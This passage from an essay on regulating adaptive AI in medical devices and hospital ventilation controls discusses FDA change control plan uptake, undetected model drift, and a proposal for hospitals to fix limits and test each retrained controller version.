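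Few companies have used a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 among 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), three of them in anaesthesiology. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the second study covers far fewer devices than the first study's average of 265 a year. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose lung scarring but does not control anything. Its company used a plan to update it under the same statistical targets as the original (*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*).

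Most manufacturers still lock their models once a device is on sale, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI. It adds that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because no single reportable event occurs. A locked model could therefore lose accuracy for years without appearing there. The European Union is considering similar plans for medical devices, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* warns that they would help only with changes a company can foresee when it applies.

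### The program nobody reviews

A combination of approval before sale, firm dose limits and a fallback that staff have practised would suit bedside devices. A clinician should choose the target, such as a glucose range or depth of sedation, and watch the patient. If the clinician had to approve each adjustment, the device would lose its main advantage. Any learned part should stay fixed between tested versions, unless it adapts only a few settings within limits that engineers have tested, as a pump might when adapting to its user.

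Building systems need protection separate from the learned controller more than bedside devices do, because nearby staff may not notice a fault and some patients cannot leave. The learned controller can choose temperatures and schedules for the central plant, while conventional control loops with their own sensors hold the airflow and pressure in critical rooms. People should approve changes to a room's use. An infection-control nurse who knows that a patient with suspected tuberculosis is about to move into an ordinary room should be able to exclude that room from energy saving immediately.

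Regulation covers these systems unevenly. Lenz's *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* distinguishes control of a physical measurement, such as pressure, from control of the patient's physiology, which creates new kinds of risk. The FDA's closed-loop guidance addresses physiological control. A ventilation controller regulates room pressure and is not normally a medical device. Building standards apply to it, but they specify results, such as 12 air changes an hour, not the kind of program that produces them. An inspection that finds every room within its limits doesn't show that the rooms will stay within them after the supplier retrains the controller.

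A hospital could close much of this gap by borrowing the change control plan. Before installing a learned controller, its engineers and infection-control staff would agree which settings the supplier may retrain, which limits must stay fixed, and which tests each version must pass, using recorded events including door openings, clogged filters and power cuts. They would compare every version with the first. Accreditors already check how hospitals test their generators, and could also ask to see these results.
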